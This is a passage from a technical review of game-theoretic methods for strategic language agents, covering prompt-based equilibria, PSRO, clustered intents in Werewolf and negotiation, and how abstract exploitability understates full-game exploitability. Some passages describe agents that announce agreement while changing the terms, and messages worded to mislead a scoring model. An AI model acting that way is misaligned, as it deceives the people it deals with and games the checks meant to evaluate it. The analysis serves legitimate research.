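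Random errors of this kind would mostly add noise. Errors that depend on the instruction are worse because the solver will optimise for them. For example, if an assertive player tends to end on a bold counter-proposal, the scorer will give assertiveness too high a payoff and the equilibrium will contain too much of it. An opponent who could write any text could also look for wording that gets the wrong score. He et al. avoided this problem in their bargaining task, where the payoff depended on an explicit price.

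### NashConv, and the deviations it counts

Gemp and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf version of CFR on these trees and reported the NashConv of the resulting strategies. They also reported CFR gain, which is how much more one player earns by switching from the instruction "any" to the CFR strategy while everyone else keeps using "any". That instruction stands in for a language model without guidance.

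In the revised paper, which averages over 200 games per domain, NashConv was 0.024 in debate and CFR gain was 0.106. In the other two domains, NashConv was 0.010 and 0.009, and CFR gain was 0.037 and 0.038, respectively. The remaining incentive to deviate was therefore about a quarter of what a player had gained by switching away from "any". The early version also solved 67 scheduling games in which the moves were days and payoffs ran from 0 to 20. NashConv in those games was 0.417 and CFR gain was 1.596, or about 2% and 8% of the payoff range.

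These games are not zero-sum, so CFR guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others carried on as before. The low NashConv is therefore useful as a direct check on the result.

What it checks is narrow, however. The deviating player may choose a different recipient or instruction at any of their information sets, and may make that choice depend on everything said so far. But the instruction has to come from the same list, and the same language model has to write the message with one of the same seeds. The same model also does the scoring. NashConv therefore leaves out a player who

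- uses an instruction that isn't on the list,
- writes the message by hand or with another model, or
- words a message to mislead the scoring model.

This is abstract exploitability, and it doesn't even cover everything the listed instructions could produce. With only a few seeds, the instruction "use a calm tone" leads to only a few possible messages at any point. Both the strategies and the deviations are fitted to those messages, and a new seed would produce a conversation that isn't in the tree.

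The direction of the error is clear if the rest of the game stays the same. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) defines an equilibrium in which players choose prompts and a fixed language model turns each prompt into a probability for every action. Zhu proves that, against a given opponent, the best reply available through prompts cannot earn more than the best unrestricted reply, because every reply available through prompts is also available without the restriction. The proof doesn't establish the size of the gap, and Zhu doesn't measure it.

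### Growing the list with PSRO

Gemp and colleagues adapted PSRO to search for instructions that a fixed list misses, replacing reinforcement learning with a language model that suggests new ones. Their procedure, Prompt-Space Response Oracles, keeps PSRO's loop but fills the table with average payoffs from simulated conversations. They solved the table with replicator dynamics, a method in which instructions that do better than average gain probability and the rest lose it. For each player, the language model then suggests several instructions that aren't on the list. The software tests each one against the opponent's current mix and adds the one with the highest payoff. The loop ends when no player's search returns anything new.

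The run in the revised paper starts with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any". The first search returns "angry" as an approximate best response, and the next ones return "relaxed" and "enthusiastic".

The first of these additions matters most for interpreting exploitability. Once the solver has found an equilibrium over the four original tones, no single tone does better than the mix, so a NashConv over those four would be close to zero. If "angry" earns more against the same mix, a player can gain by deviating, and the earlier score left out this gain only because "angry" wasn't on the list. Similarly, if paper is removed from rock-paper-scissors, everyone plays rock, and a player can gain by switching to paper once it is allowed again.

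The run suggests that this happened but doesn't prove it. Gemp and colleagues don't say how much more "angry" earned. The payoffs are averages over a limited number of conversations, and the highest of several noisy scores is often high partly by luck. Replicator dynamics also guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium in these games, so the starting mix may not have been an exact equilibrium even among the four tones.

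The early version does show that additions could receive much of the equilibrium probability. In fruit trading, "submissive" had the most probability at first, but by the end "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic" predominated. The paper speculates that "submissive" works by appealing to the other model's sense of fairness. Experiments that assign emotions to negotiators are a better test of such explanations.

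They also computed the Nash bargaining solution, which selects a compromise by criteria such as symmetry and efficiency. In fruit trading, this solution was "calm", which was not among the main tones in the equilibrium. Both players may therefore do better by staying calm, even though each has an incentive to be more forceful.

The search stops when a handful of suggested instructions fail to beat the current mix, which does not show that the list is complete. Suppose that one in fifty of the instructions the model might suggest would be an improvement. Ten independent suggestions would contain no improvement 82% of the time, and fifty would contain none 36% of the time. If the model never generates a certain kind of instruction, no number of suggestions will find it.

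The runs show little sign of having converged on one list. A scheduling run in the early version started from the same four tones and also found "angry" first, but then added "happy" and "sad". *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that NashConv can be computed exactly only in games small enough to search exhaustively for best responses. In larger games, researchers have to estimate it with learned responses, and a weak search makes a strategy look safer than it is.

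The search also leaves out strategies that change tone partway through a conversation. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that this version of PSRO picks an instruction at the start and keeps it throughout. CFR can switch from "calm" to "assertive" after a bad offer, but only within its fixed list of instructions. Neither experiment tests a player who can both switch instructions mid-conversation and go beyond a fixed list.

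### Imitating the solver

Solving a new tree for every conversation would be too slow, so Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the solutions. They generated 200 games and ran ten iterations of CFR on each. For every information set, they saved a numerical summary of the situation and the probability CFR gave to each tone. The network learned to predict these probabilities from the summary, so it can recommend a tone in games that haven't been solved with CFR.

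One test of the network is a game in which players choose between it and an unguided language model, which always gets the instruction "any". In equilibrium, players chose the network more often than the unguided model in scheduling, and about 76% of the time in fruit trading.

Gemp and colleagues interpret a share above half as a sign of higher payoffs. This reading is loose, because every option a player uses in a mixed Nash equilibrium earns the same payoff against the opponent's mix. The network's 76% share means it is a large part of a stable mix, but its average payoff against a given opponent would measure improvement more directly. The opponent is also weak, so the result is not evidence that the network is hard to exploit.

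### Prompts, programs and populations as strategies

Li and colleagues' system is the most direct extension among the later ones. They study Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a policy for revealing information and a receiver who knows the policy decides what to do. In their main example, a third of a professor's students are strong. An employer earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor earns 1 for every student hired. An honest professor places a third of the students. The professor's best policy in theory is to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then equally likely to be strong or weak, so the employer is just willing to hire, and two-thirds of the students get jobs.

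A move in this system is a piece of a prompt, with a category such as "tone" and a content such as "positive". A language model proposes both, so the search can discover new categories as well as new tones. Gemp and colleagues had outlined this kind of search but had not tested it. In games with several rounds, the move is a small program that reads the history and writes the prompt, which lets a sender be honest early and deceptive later. The receiver's prompt includes the sender's chosen instructions because persuasion theory assumes that the sender's policy is public, whereas in Gemp and colleagues' games the instruction is private.

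Li and colleagues found that exploitability fell to about 0.1 after ten iterations. But they report this for a version in which a language model rates how strongly each letter supports the student and the system then pushes the rating to one of two extremes, so the letter effectively counts as "recommend" or "don't recommend". For the version with free-text letters, they report how often the sender lies or tells the truth. They also keep only the ten most probable prompts. Keeping far fewer made results clearly worse, while keeping more than ten to fifteen made little difference. This suggests that the extra prompts added little, though the search may have missed a better one.

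In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a good reply to one particular opponent rather than an equilibrium. Before each turn in a repeated negotiation, a language model brainstorms five strategies, such as tit-for-tat or a fair split, and turns each into an offer and message. It then simulates the rest of the negotiation against a model of the opponent and uses the candidate that earns the most. Brainstorming strategies first usually worked better than sampling five messages independently. With Llama 3.3 playing the seller, brainstorming raised the score by 14.74 on the paper's scale, while independent sampling lowered it by 1.28.

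Liu and colleagues report rewards, not exploitability, but one of their proofs bears on exploitability. For any strategy in their negotiation games, there is an opponent against whom it earns at most 1/M of the best possible reward, where M is the number of messages the player could send. With free text, M is so large that the share a strategy can guarantee is practically zero. For example, an opponent might accept a good offer only if it comes with one particular phrase. Such an opponent is artificial, but the proof shows how much can depend on wording in principle. In experiments with more ordinary opponents, they compared seven prompts, including "cunning", "desperate" and "fairness valuing", and found that none was consistently best.

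Other systems apply the same loop to different kinds of text. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), the moves are written guidelines, and the negotiation ends when neither side adds a new guideline. This stopping rule has the same weakness as the one for tones. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a competition agent whose solver handles only the numbers, while a language model writes the accompanying message.

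In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write each new strategy as a program. They tested this on card games and 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, not on dialogue. For rock-paper-scissors, they measured exploitability as a strategy's worst result against 43 existing programs. It averaged 25.2 for their least exploitable version and 423.2 for ordinary PSRO with reinforcement learning. An opponent built to beat the strategy could do better than any of the 43, so these figures are also lower bounds on exploitability.

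In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) object to small sets of tones, arguing that equilibria over such sets may be of limited use for predicting what happens once agents can do something else. In their game, a move is a weighting of human subpopulations. They train one language model on the responses of each group, and a player decides how much weight to give each model, for example 70% to one group and 30% to another. The moves therefore form a continuous range, and under their assumptions about payoffs they can derive equilibria from a formula. The player can then deviate to any weighting, so the search problem disappears. But the payoffs in their social media example depend on group sizes, the consistency of a player's mix and its similarity to other players' mixes, so two posts from the same mix count the same even if their content differs.

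## Intent sets learned from data

A person or a language model had to think of and name each intent described so far, such as propose(150), a move to Belgium or an angry tone. Researchers can instead collect many messages, have an algorithm sort them into groups, and treat each group as an intent. The resulting set can include strategies that nobody thought to list. The algorithm's measure of similarity between messages determines what the set leaves out.

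### From hand-written acts to learned codes

He et al. wrote their bargaining acts by hand, partly because reinforcement learning causes problems when an agent chooses every word. They trained one such agent to get a good price, and it almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. Its three most common sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. A second agent, trained for the same goal, chose only the acts. People rated its behaviour as more human, giving it 2.8 out of 5 and the first agent 1.7.

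The act-based agent had a different weakness. It learned to keep repeating the same offer because its training partner, a model that imitated recorded human dialogues, often gave in after a few turns. Real people got annoyed, and only 22% of the agent's conversations with them ended in a deal, compared with 91% of conversations between two people. The problem came from the training partner's unrealistic replies to insistence, not from the list of acts, which includes "insist".

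Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, replaced written acts with learned codes. In their task, two players divide books, hats and balls, which each player values differently, and score only if they enter compatible agreements at the end. The system learns 50 codes for each collection of items. A model reduces each message to one code, then predicts the next message and the likely deal from the codes alone. For every message in the training data, the algorithm tries all 50 codes, keeps the one that fits best and adjusts the model to make that choice more likely. The code never has to reproduce the message itself, so it need not preserve wording that doesn't affect what follows.

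Yarats and Lewis then trained one model to turn codes into text and another to choose the next code. They used reinforcement learning to change only the model that chooses codes, so the language stayed intact. Their best agent also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message, and it averaged 7.45 points against people. A word-by-word agent with the same kind of simulation averaged 6.99.

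Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, trained codes to help reproduce the reply. A code can combine several variables, so ten variables with five values each would allow almost ten million codes. During reinforcement learning, the agent then chooses one code per turn instead of choosing each word. On MultiWoz, a set of conversations in which an assistant makes recommendations and supplies details, this method beat the previous best result by 18.2 percentage points. The reward affects which code the agent picks but not which messages share a code.

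### Grouping by meaning and grouping by effect

Zhao and colleagues' codes group messages by what they say, while Yarats and Lewis's group them by what happens next. These groupings can differ a lot because, as Yarats and Lewis point out, replacing "one" with "two" hardly changes a sentence but can change the deal considerably. Messages with different wording can also have the same effect. If the players are dividing two books, a hat and two balls, a message asking for the hat and one book proposes the same split as one that refuses to give up the hat but offers a book and both balls. Yarats and Lewis's system gave these two messages the same code.

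*ARIA* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025), a paper on training language agents, uses a precise version of grouping by effect called ε-bisimulation. Two messages are ε-bisimilar if, at any point in the conversation, swapping one for the other changes the immediate reward and the probabilities of what happens next by at most ε each. If ε is zero, a best responder loses nothing by treating the two messages as one move, which is not guaranteed when messages are grouped by similar meaning.

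However, a message's effect depends on the listener. Yarats and Lewis learned the effects of messages from recorded conversations between people, and two messages that drew the same replies from those people might draw different replies from a language model. Some of their agents that simulated future turns learned to announce agreement while changing the terms, for instance by answering an offer of two hats with "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". This worked against the researchers' models, but the researchers expected it to frustrate people.

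Grouping messages by meaning is easier because it needs no data on how conversations turn out. An embedding model can do most of the grouping. It turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. More recent systems mostly use this approach.

### Werewolf with clusters as intents

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) use embeddings to build an abstract game and then solve it with CFR. They call their method Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO).

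Werewolf is a party game of hidden roles. In Xu and colleagues' seven-player text version, two players are Werewolves and know each other's roles. The other five, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers, form the Village side and know only their own roles. Each night, the Werewolves choose a player to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player without knowing the Werewolves' choice. If the Doctor protects the player the Werewolves chose, nobody dies. The next day, the survivors speak once each in a fixed order and then vote simultaneously. The player with the most votes leaves the game without revealing their role. The Village side wins when both Werewolves are out, and the Werewolves win as soon as they make up half of the remaining players.

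Night actions and votes already come from short lists, so only the speeches need intents. To collect speeches, Xu and colleagues have the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct play 1,000 games against itself. For each speech, they prompt the model to write three candidate statements, each strategically different from the earlier ones, and the software uses one at random.

An embedding model from OpenAI then turns every statement into 1,536 numbers, and k-means clustering sorts each role's statements into k groups. K-means places k central points among the statements, then repeatedly assigns each statement to the nearest point and moves each point to the average of its statements. The Werewolves start with three clusters, and the Seer, Doctor and Villagers with two each. Each later iteration of the whole procedure adds one cluster per role.

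In the abstract game, a player whose turn it is to speak chooses a cluster. The game records the chosen clusters but not what the players said. It is still too large for an ordinary CFR table, so Xu and colleagues use Deep CFR, in which a neural network estimates the regret for each action. They also limit the search by having the algorithm compare alternatives for a few moves and then finish the game with the strategies it already has.

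Xu and colleagues describe the resulting strategies as near-optimal, but CFR's guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. This game has seven players, and most Village players don't know who their teammates are. The payoffs are not zero-sum either. A player gets 300 points for a win and loses 300 for a defeat, but can also earn smaller rewards, such as 20 points for a Village player who votes for a Werewolf.

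The next step is to train the language model to follow the strategy, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The pairs come from the three candidates in each speaking turn, and the regret of the candidates' clusters determines which response in a pair is preferred.

The paper describes candidates with lower regret as preferable, but under its formula, as in ordinary CFR, better actions have higher regret. The appendix is consistent with the formula, so the sentence about lower regret is probably a slip. Training the model to prefer lower regret would have taught it to avoid the statements CFR recommends, and its rising win rates would then be hard to explain.

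After fine-tuning, the model plays more games and the algorithm clusters its new statements. In the first iteration, the Werewolves' statements included one cluster in which they pretended to be Villagers or hid their role, a smaller one in which they falsely claimed to be the Seer or Doctor, and a third in which they gave themselves away by mistake. The third cluster later disappeared, and new ones formed, including false Seer claims with invented results and statements defending the other Werewolf while casting suspicion on somebody else. The Seer at first either stayed silent about the role or revealed it, but learned to ask all the Villagers to vote for the same suspect.

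### One cluster, opposite strategies

Suppose a Werewolf is considering two statements:

- "I am the Seer, and last night I saw that player_2 is a Werewolf."
- "I am the Seer, and last night I saw that player_2 is not a Werewolf."

The statements differ by one word, so an embedding model is likely to place them close together. Both also match Xu and colleagues' description of the cluster of false Seer claims with invented results. But if player_2 is the other Werewolf, the first statement encourages the village to vote out the speaker's partner, while the second protects the partner. If both statements fall in that cluster, they are the same move in the abstract game and have the same regret, so DPO can't learn from the regret to prefer one over the other.

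A better embedding would not fully solve this, because there are too few clusters to show who is being accused, let alone to separate accusations from defences. At the start of the game, a speaker can accuse any of six other players, but even in the third iteration the Werewolves have only five clusters and the other roles have four.

### Werewolf results

Xu and colleagues tested the agent from each iteration in 100 games against the agent from the third. The win rates were as follows.

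| Iteration | As Werewolves | As the Village side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |

The agents also got better at guessing roles. On the Village side, their accuracy at identifying Werewolves rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Two further iterations brought the win rates only to 0.76 and 0.30, which Xu and colleagues interpret as convergence. They note that the procedure must eventually cover every possible message, but their upper limit on how many iterations this takes is the number of possible messages. The levelling-off after five iterations therefore shows that the agent had stopped improving in these matches, not that the clusters cover every useful strategy.

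The ranges in the table are wide. If the 100 games are independent, the standard error of the difference between 0.54 and 0.73 is about 0.07, so the Werewolves' improvement is probably real. The Village side's improvement of 0.09 is only about one and a half times its standard error.

The researchers also compared LSPO with a "Cicero-like" agent that chooses from 13 fixed actions, such as "claim to be a Seer" and "do not reveal role". Like Cicero, this agent separates planning from writing, but it uses reinforcement learning to choose the action and a prompted language model to write the statement. The appendix lists only 11 actions, including "target" actions for five of the seven players, so the missing two are probably the "target" actions for player_4 and player_6.

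The Cicero-like agent won 0.44 ± 0.05 of its games, averaged over both sides, and LSPO won 0.50 ± 0.11. The opponent was always the final LSPO agent, so LSPO was playing itself and its overall score had to be 0.50. The Cicero-like agent won 0.66 of its games as the Werewolves and 0.21 as the Village, while LSPO won 0.73 and 0.27. Each difference is about one standard error, so 100 games are too few to show that LSPO is better.

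Even a clear win for LSPO would not have shown that learned clusters are better than written actions, because LSPO also fine-tunes its language model. A fairer test is the first-iteration agent without fine-tuning, which uses CFR to choose a cluster and prompts the model with examples from that cluster. Against the same opponent, its win rates were 0.47 as the Werewolves and 0.15 as the Village side, both worse than the Cicero-like agent's. This isn't a clean comparison either, because the agent had only two or three clusters per role and a different training method. The written list does have one advantage over the clusters, because its "target" actions name a player.

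The strongest rival, from *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2024), had no fixed intent set. A language model writes several candidates, and a trained policy picks one. The agent's overall win rate was 0.47. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, go further and reject separating decisions from wording. They have different models play Werewolf together, label individual responses as desirable or unacceptable, and train the language model on those labels. This avoids having to decide which statements are equivalent, but leaves no small game for CFR to solve.

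### Pooling rewards across similar messages

ARIA, a method by Yang and colleagues, uses clusters to estimate how good a message is. In a negotiation, the reward usually comes at the end, and most messages occur only once in the training data. A sensible offer may therefore get a reward of 0 because of a mistake several turns later.

To reduce this noise, ARIA embeds every message and groups similar ones. It starts with each message in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It then represents the conversation so far as a sequence of group labels. When messages have the same label and the same history, ARIA assigns the average of their rewards to each message. For example, if two similar opening offers lead to a win and a loss, each gets 0.5, ignoring the discount for later turns. Reinforcement learning then makes messages with higher average rewards more likely.

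The reward also helps to set the number of clusters, although the embedding still determines which messages are similar. Standard measures of clustering quality favoured only two clusters for negotiation because the messages were so similar. Yang and colleagues instead add clusters one at a time and calculate how much each addition changes the pooled rewards. They stop when the average change stays below 0.01 over a run of further splits.

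The method was tested in two games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first game, the players divide a sum of money that loses value with each round. In the second, they agree on the price of a product. A win means earning more than the opponent, so a profitable deal still counts as a loss if the opponent gains more from it.

| | Dividing money | Agreeing on a price |
|---|---|---|
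| Untrained model | 29.3% | 38.3% |
| Best other training method | 50.1% | 42.4% |
| ARIA, first iteration | 53.2% | 45.8% |
| ARIA, third iteration | 58.0% | 48.8% |

The first-iteration win rates depended on the number of clusters. With a looser threshold, which gave four clusters for dividing money and two for agreeing on a price, they fell to 43.9% and 38.0%. With a stricter threshold and 100 clusters in each game, they were 46.6% and 35.8%. Too few clusters give the same reward to messages that should get different ones, while too many leave few messages in each cluster to average over.

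Yang and colleagues prove that pooling adds little bias if all the messages in a cluster are ε-bisimilar. But they cluster messages by their embeddings, which does not guarantee ε-bisimilarity, and they acknowledge that embeddings can miss fine differences in behaviour. Small differences can also add up over a conversation. In their proof, the long-run values of two messages in a cluster can differ by up to 2ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the per-turn discount factor. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.95, this bound is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

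### What the agent would have done

Intents can also help answer questions about how an agent would have behaved in a different situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, to hide. The question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Earlier methods work with tokens. Because the agent produced the token "2" in the woods, they raise the probability of "2" in the jungle too, and so predict that an agent that hid from the bear is more likely to face the lion.

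Pona and colleagues label the action as cautious or courageous and carry the label over instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer from the observed label which hidden factors could have produced it.
2. Use those factors to predict the label in the new situation.
3. Divide the probability of each label among the actions that fit it, in proportion to how likely the agent was to choose them anyway.

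Suppose the agent normally chooses options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and options 1 and 3 are both cautious. If the bear episode raises the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.9, the probabilities of the three options become 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54.

In one experiment, the researchers altered GPT-2 XL so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and asked how 250 existing biographies would have continued. With the person's profession as the label, the most likely profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for the token-based method. In another experiment, they changed a word in the prompt for a Reddit comment and tracked the comment's emotion. With Llama-3.2-1B, the emotion changed in 5% of cases, compared with 37% for the token-based method. When another language model discovered the labels itself, the rates for the comments were 41% and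 67%, respectively.

The method is designed to preserve the label, so these tests partly measure whether it works as designed. They can't show what the model would really have written. Pona and colleagues also warn that labels can be too coarse, which loses important detail, or too fine, which makes results harder to interpret.

Their labels do depend on the situation as well as the text, unlike Xu and colleagues' clusters. "Vote for player_2" means something different for a Werewolf when player_2 is the other Werewolf, and a cluster based only on the sentence's embedding cannot reflect this.

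### Win rate and exploitability

A win rate against a few opponents depends on which opponents the researchers chose, so it does not measure exploitability. For example, between ARIA's second and third iterations, its win rate in dividing money rose by about five percentage points against GPT-4o and four against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell from 67.3% to 55.8% against DeepSeek-V3, and none of these models had been trained to beat it.

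Xu and colleagues measure exploitability only in a version of rock-paper-scissors with two extra moves, Spock and lizard. Each move beats two others and loses to the other two. An agent that knows only the three original moves and plays each a third of the time would be playing the equilibrium strategy of the original game. In the full game, an opponent can always play Spock, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper, and win a third of a point per round on average. By its third iteration, LSPO had found all five moves and played them equally often, so its exploitability was zero.

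This test is conclusive because five moves are easy to list. Werewolf has no such list of statements, and Xu and colleagues report no exploitability score for it, over clusters or free text. They warn that an agent with an optimal strategy over a limited set of actions could still be easy to exploit with an unfamiliar statement. To look for such a statement, they could have frozen the LSPO agents and trained a new player to beat them, as Anthony and colleagues did with moves in Diplomacy. The new player would have had to write its own statements, because one limited to the existing clusters would have tested only abstract exploitability.

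## What a low exploitability score in the abstract game implies for the full game

Zhu proved that limiting a player to prompts cannot raise the player's best payoff, and the proof also applies to intents. If the opponent's messages reach the real agent and the payoffs are right, abstract exploitability is therefore a lower bound on full exploitability. A high score reveals a weakness, but the agent can still have large weaknesses if its score is low. Poker researchers who measured both kinds of exploitability found that one program was more than 25 times as exploitable when its opponent could make bets outside the program's own list.

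### Why the abstract score is a lower bound

Let M be the set of messages a player can send in the full game, such as all strings of up to 200 tokens, and let Z be the set of intents. At any point in the conversation, the labeller L maps a message in M to an intent in Z, and the generator G maps an intent in Z to a message in M.

Let π be the strategy of the agent under test, which reads the actual text. An opponent in the abstract game follows some strategy s for choosing intents, and the generator turns each choice into a message. The result, G(s), is a strategy for the full game. Let S be the set of all strategies for choosing intents, T the set of all strategies for writing messages, and w(t, π) what the opponent earns on average by playing t against the agent. Every G(s) belongs to T, and the maximum over part of a set can't exceed the maximum over the whole set, so

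max over s in S of w(G(s), π) ≤ max over t in T of w(t, π).

Subtracting the same baseline from both sides of the inequality turns these payoffs into exploitability scores. In a two-player zero-sum game, the baseline is the opponent's equilibrium payoff in the full game. In bargaining, it is the opponent's current payoff, so both sides measure the gain from deviating. Using the abstract game's equilibrium value as the baseline for the abstract score can break the inequality, because the two games may have different values.

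### A plea that the intents don't record

Suppose a buyer can make a high or a low offer, and a deal creates a surplus of 10 for the two sides to share. If the seller refuses, both get nothing. The seller is a language agent that usually rejects low offers but accepts them from most buyers who plead.

| Buyer's message | Buyer's share | Chance that the seller accepts | Buyer's expected payoff | Seller's expected payoff |
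|---|---|---|---|---|
| High offer | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Low offer, stated plainly | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Low offer, phrased as a plea | 8 | 80% | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The intent set contains only "high offer" and "low offer". If the generator phrases 1% of low offers as pleas, the measured value of a low offer is 0.99 × 2.4 + 0.01 × 6.4 = 2.44. A buyer who makes high offers earns 4.5, so the buyer's measured gain from deviating is 0. In the full game, the buyer can phrase every low offer as a plea and earn 6.4, a gain of 1.9. The seller's expected payoff then falls from 4.5 to 1.6. The seller loses more than the buyer gains because fewer offers end in a deal.

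Running more simulations would estimate the 2.44 more precisely but would not reveal the weakness. A low offer would look better than a high one only if more than 52.5% of the generator's low offers were pleas. An analyst who reads the transcripts might notice that pleas succeed unusually often, but a sample of 100 low offers has a 37% chance of containing no pleas.

Accepting a low offer that comes with a plea earns the seller more than refusing, which earns nothing, but it harms the seller by giving buyers an incentive to make such offers. Making "low offer with a plea" a separate intent would raise the abstract score to 1.9, but a person or a search procedure has to find that intent first, as PSRO did when it added "angry" to Gemp and colleagues' four tones. The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers have run controlled experiments on how real agents respond to pleading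 and emotion.

### When the score can be too high

The proof assumes that the opponent's messages go to the real agent. Many abstract games replace the agent with a model that receives only intents, so the score measures the model's exploitability rather than the agent's. In the plea example, such a model would accept 30.5% of low offers regardless of wording, and the score would again not show the weakness.

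A model like this can also indicate a weakness that doesn't exist. Suppose the buyers in its training data mostly made low offers for damaged goods, and sellers accepted 80% of them. If the intents don't record damage, the model predicts that low offers succeed 80% of the time and that making them yields a gain of 1.9. But if the real agent accepts only 30% of low offers for undamaged goods, however buyers phrase them, a buyer of undamaged goods gains nothing by switching to low offers.

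Wrong labels can have the same effect. If half of the messages labelled as low offers are really high ones, and there are no pleas, the apparent acceptance rate for low offers is 60%. At a payoff of 8, a low offer then seems worth 4.8, 0.3 more than a high offer. Labelling errors can also hide a weakness, for instance if the labeller labels successful pleas as "small talk".

If each strategy's measured payoff is within ε of the true one, the measured gain from deviating can be off by up to 2ε. So the NashConv of about 0.01 that Gemp and colleagues report in scheduling and fruit trading is informative about the true payoffs only if the language model's scoring errors are very small or mostly cancel out.

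### Longer lists can produce weaker strategies

One response to the plea example is to use more intents. Adding intents to the opponent's list cannot lower a fixed agent's abstract score. But researchers often solve the enlarged game again and use the new strategy, which can be easier to exploit than the old one.

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* with Leduc poker, which is small enough for exact calculations. They restricted which cards players could tell apart or which bets players could make, computed an equilibrium of each restricted game, and measured the exploitability of the first player's strategy in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. Their full no-limit game had twelve bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all-in.

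| Player's bet sizes | Opponent's bet sizes | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| All-in only | All twelve | 5.7 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | The same four | 94.0 |
| All-in only | All-in only | 238.0 |
| Pot, all-in | Pot, all-in | 373.3 |
| All twelve | Pot, all-in | 390.4 |

Every strategy in the table is an equilibrium strategy of its own restricted game, so its abstract exploitability is essentially zero. Adding pot-sized bets for both players to the all-in game raised exploitability in the full game from 238.0 to 373.3. Using a finer card abstraction also raised it, from 272.2 when neither player could distinguish a jack from a queen before the community card to 359.9 when both could.

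The opponent's list of bets affected exploitability far more than the player's. A player who could bet only all-in but prepared for all twelve of the opponent's bets was hard to exploit, while a player who had all twelve bets but prepared for only two was the easiest to exploit. Waugh and colleagues prove that if the opponent is unrestricted, a longer list for the player never makes the equilibrium strategy more exploitable. This is because the solver picks the strategy with the best worst case in the full game, and having more strategies to choose from can't make that worst case worse. If the opponent is restricted, the solver optimises for a worst case that leaves out some of the opponent's replies.

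A small zero-sum game from the same paper illustrates this. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses a, b, c or d, and the entries are the row player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees a payoff of about 5.3. If the analyst's list includes only a and b for the column player, any strategy that chooses B with probability at least 5/8 is an equilibrium strategy, including the full-game strategy of 8/9. If the analyst adds c, the only equilibrium strategy chooses B with probability 6/11. It guarantees about 6.4 in the restricted game but only about 3.3 in the full game, where the column player can reply with d. Adding c makes B less attractive, but the list still omits d, which is the reason to choose B so often in the full game.

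Adding a fifth tone or a sixth cluster could therefore make the solver's strategies more exploitable in the full game. Equilibrium strategies from the same abstract game can also differ in how exploitable they are in the full game. In one version of Leduc poker where only the opponent's view of the cards was restricted, the solver found an equilibrium strategy with a full-game exploitability of 345.7, while the best one scored 232.9. Both had an exploitability of 0 in the abstract game.

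### Translating bets that aren't on the list

Pluribus rounded some of its opponents' bets to sizes on its list. Most earlier poker programs rounded every unlisted bet this way, which researchers call translation. An intent labeller does much the same when it turns a message into an intent.

Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, studied programs that recognized only pot-sized and all-in bets. The programs treated a bet between those sizes as whichever was closer by ratio, so the dividing line was the square root of the product of the two sizes. If a pot-sized bet is $20 and an all-in bet is $980, the line is at $140, and the program treats a bet of $139 as $20. An opponent can bet $139 with strong cards and much less with weak ones, and the program will respond as if the two bets were the same. The opponent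 needs to know only which bets the program treats alike, and the method developed in the paper could usually work this out within 100 hands.

One test opponent ignored its cards. It checked or called until the first three community cards were on the table, and folded if the program then bet. Otherwise, it made the largest bet that the program would still treat as pot-sized. After the next card, it made the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. The program greatly underestimated the pot as a result, so it folded too often. The opponent won an average of $27.01 a hand in a game with blinds, or forced bets, of $1 and $2. By comparison, the winner of the previous year's computer poker competition had beaten the runner-up by $0.22 a hand.

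Soft translation reduces this problem by choosing between the two nearest listed bets at random, with the closer one more likely. The same opponent lost $5.66 a hand against a program that used soft translation. In Leduc poker, soft translation lowered exploitability in all 16 comparisons, but the program could still lose between $0.23 and $1.13 a hand.

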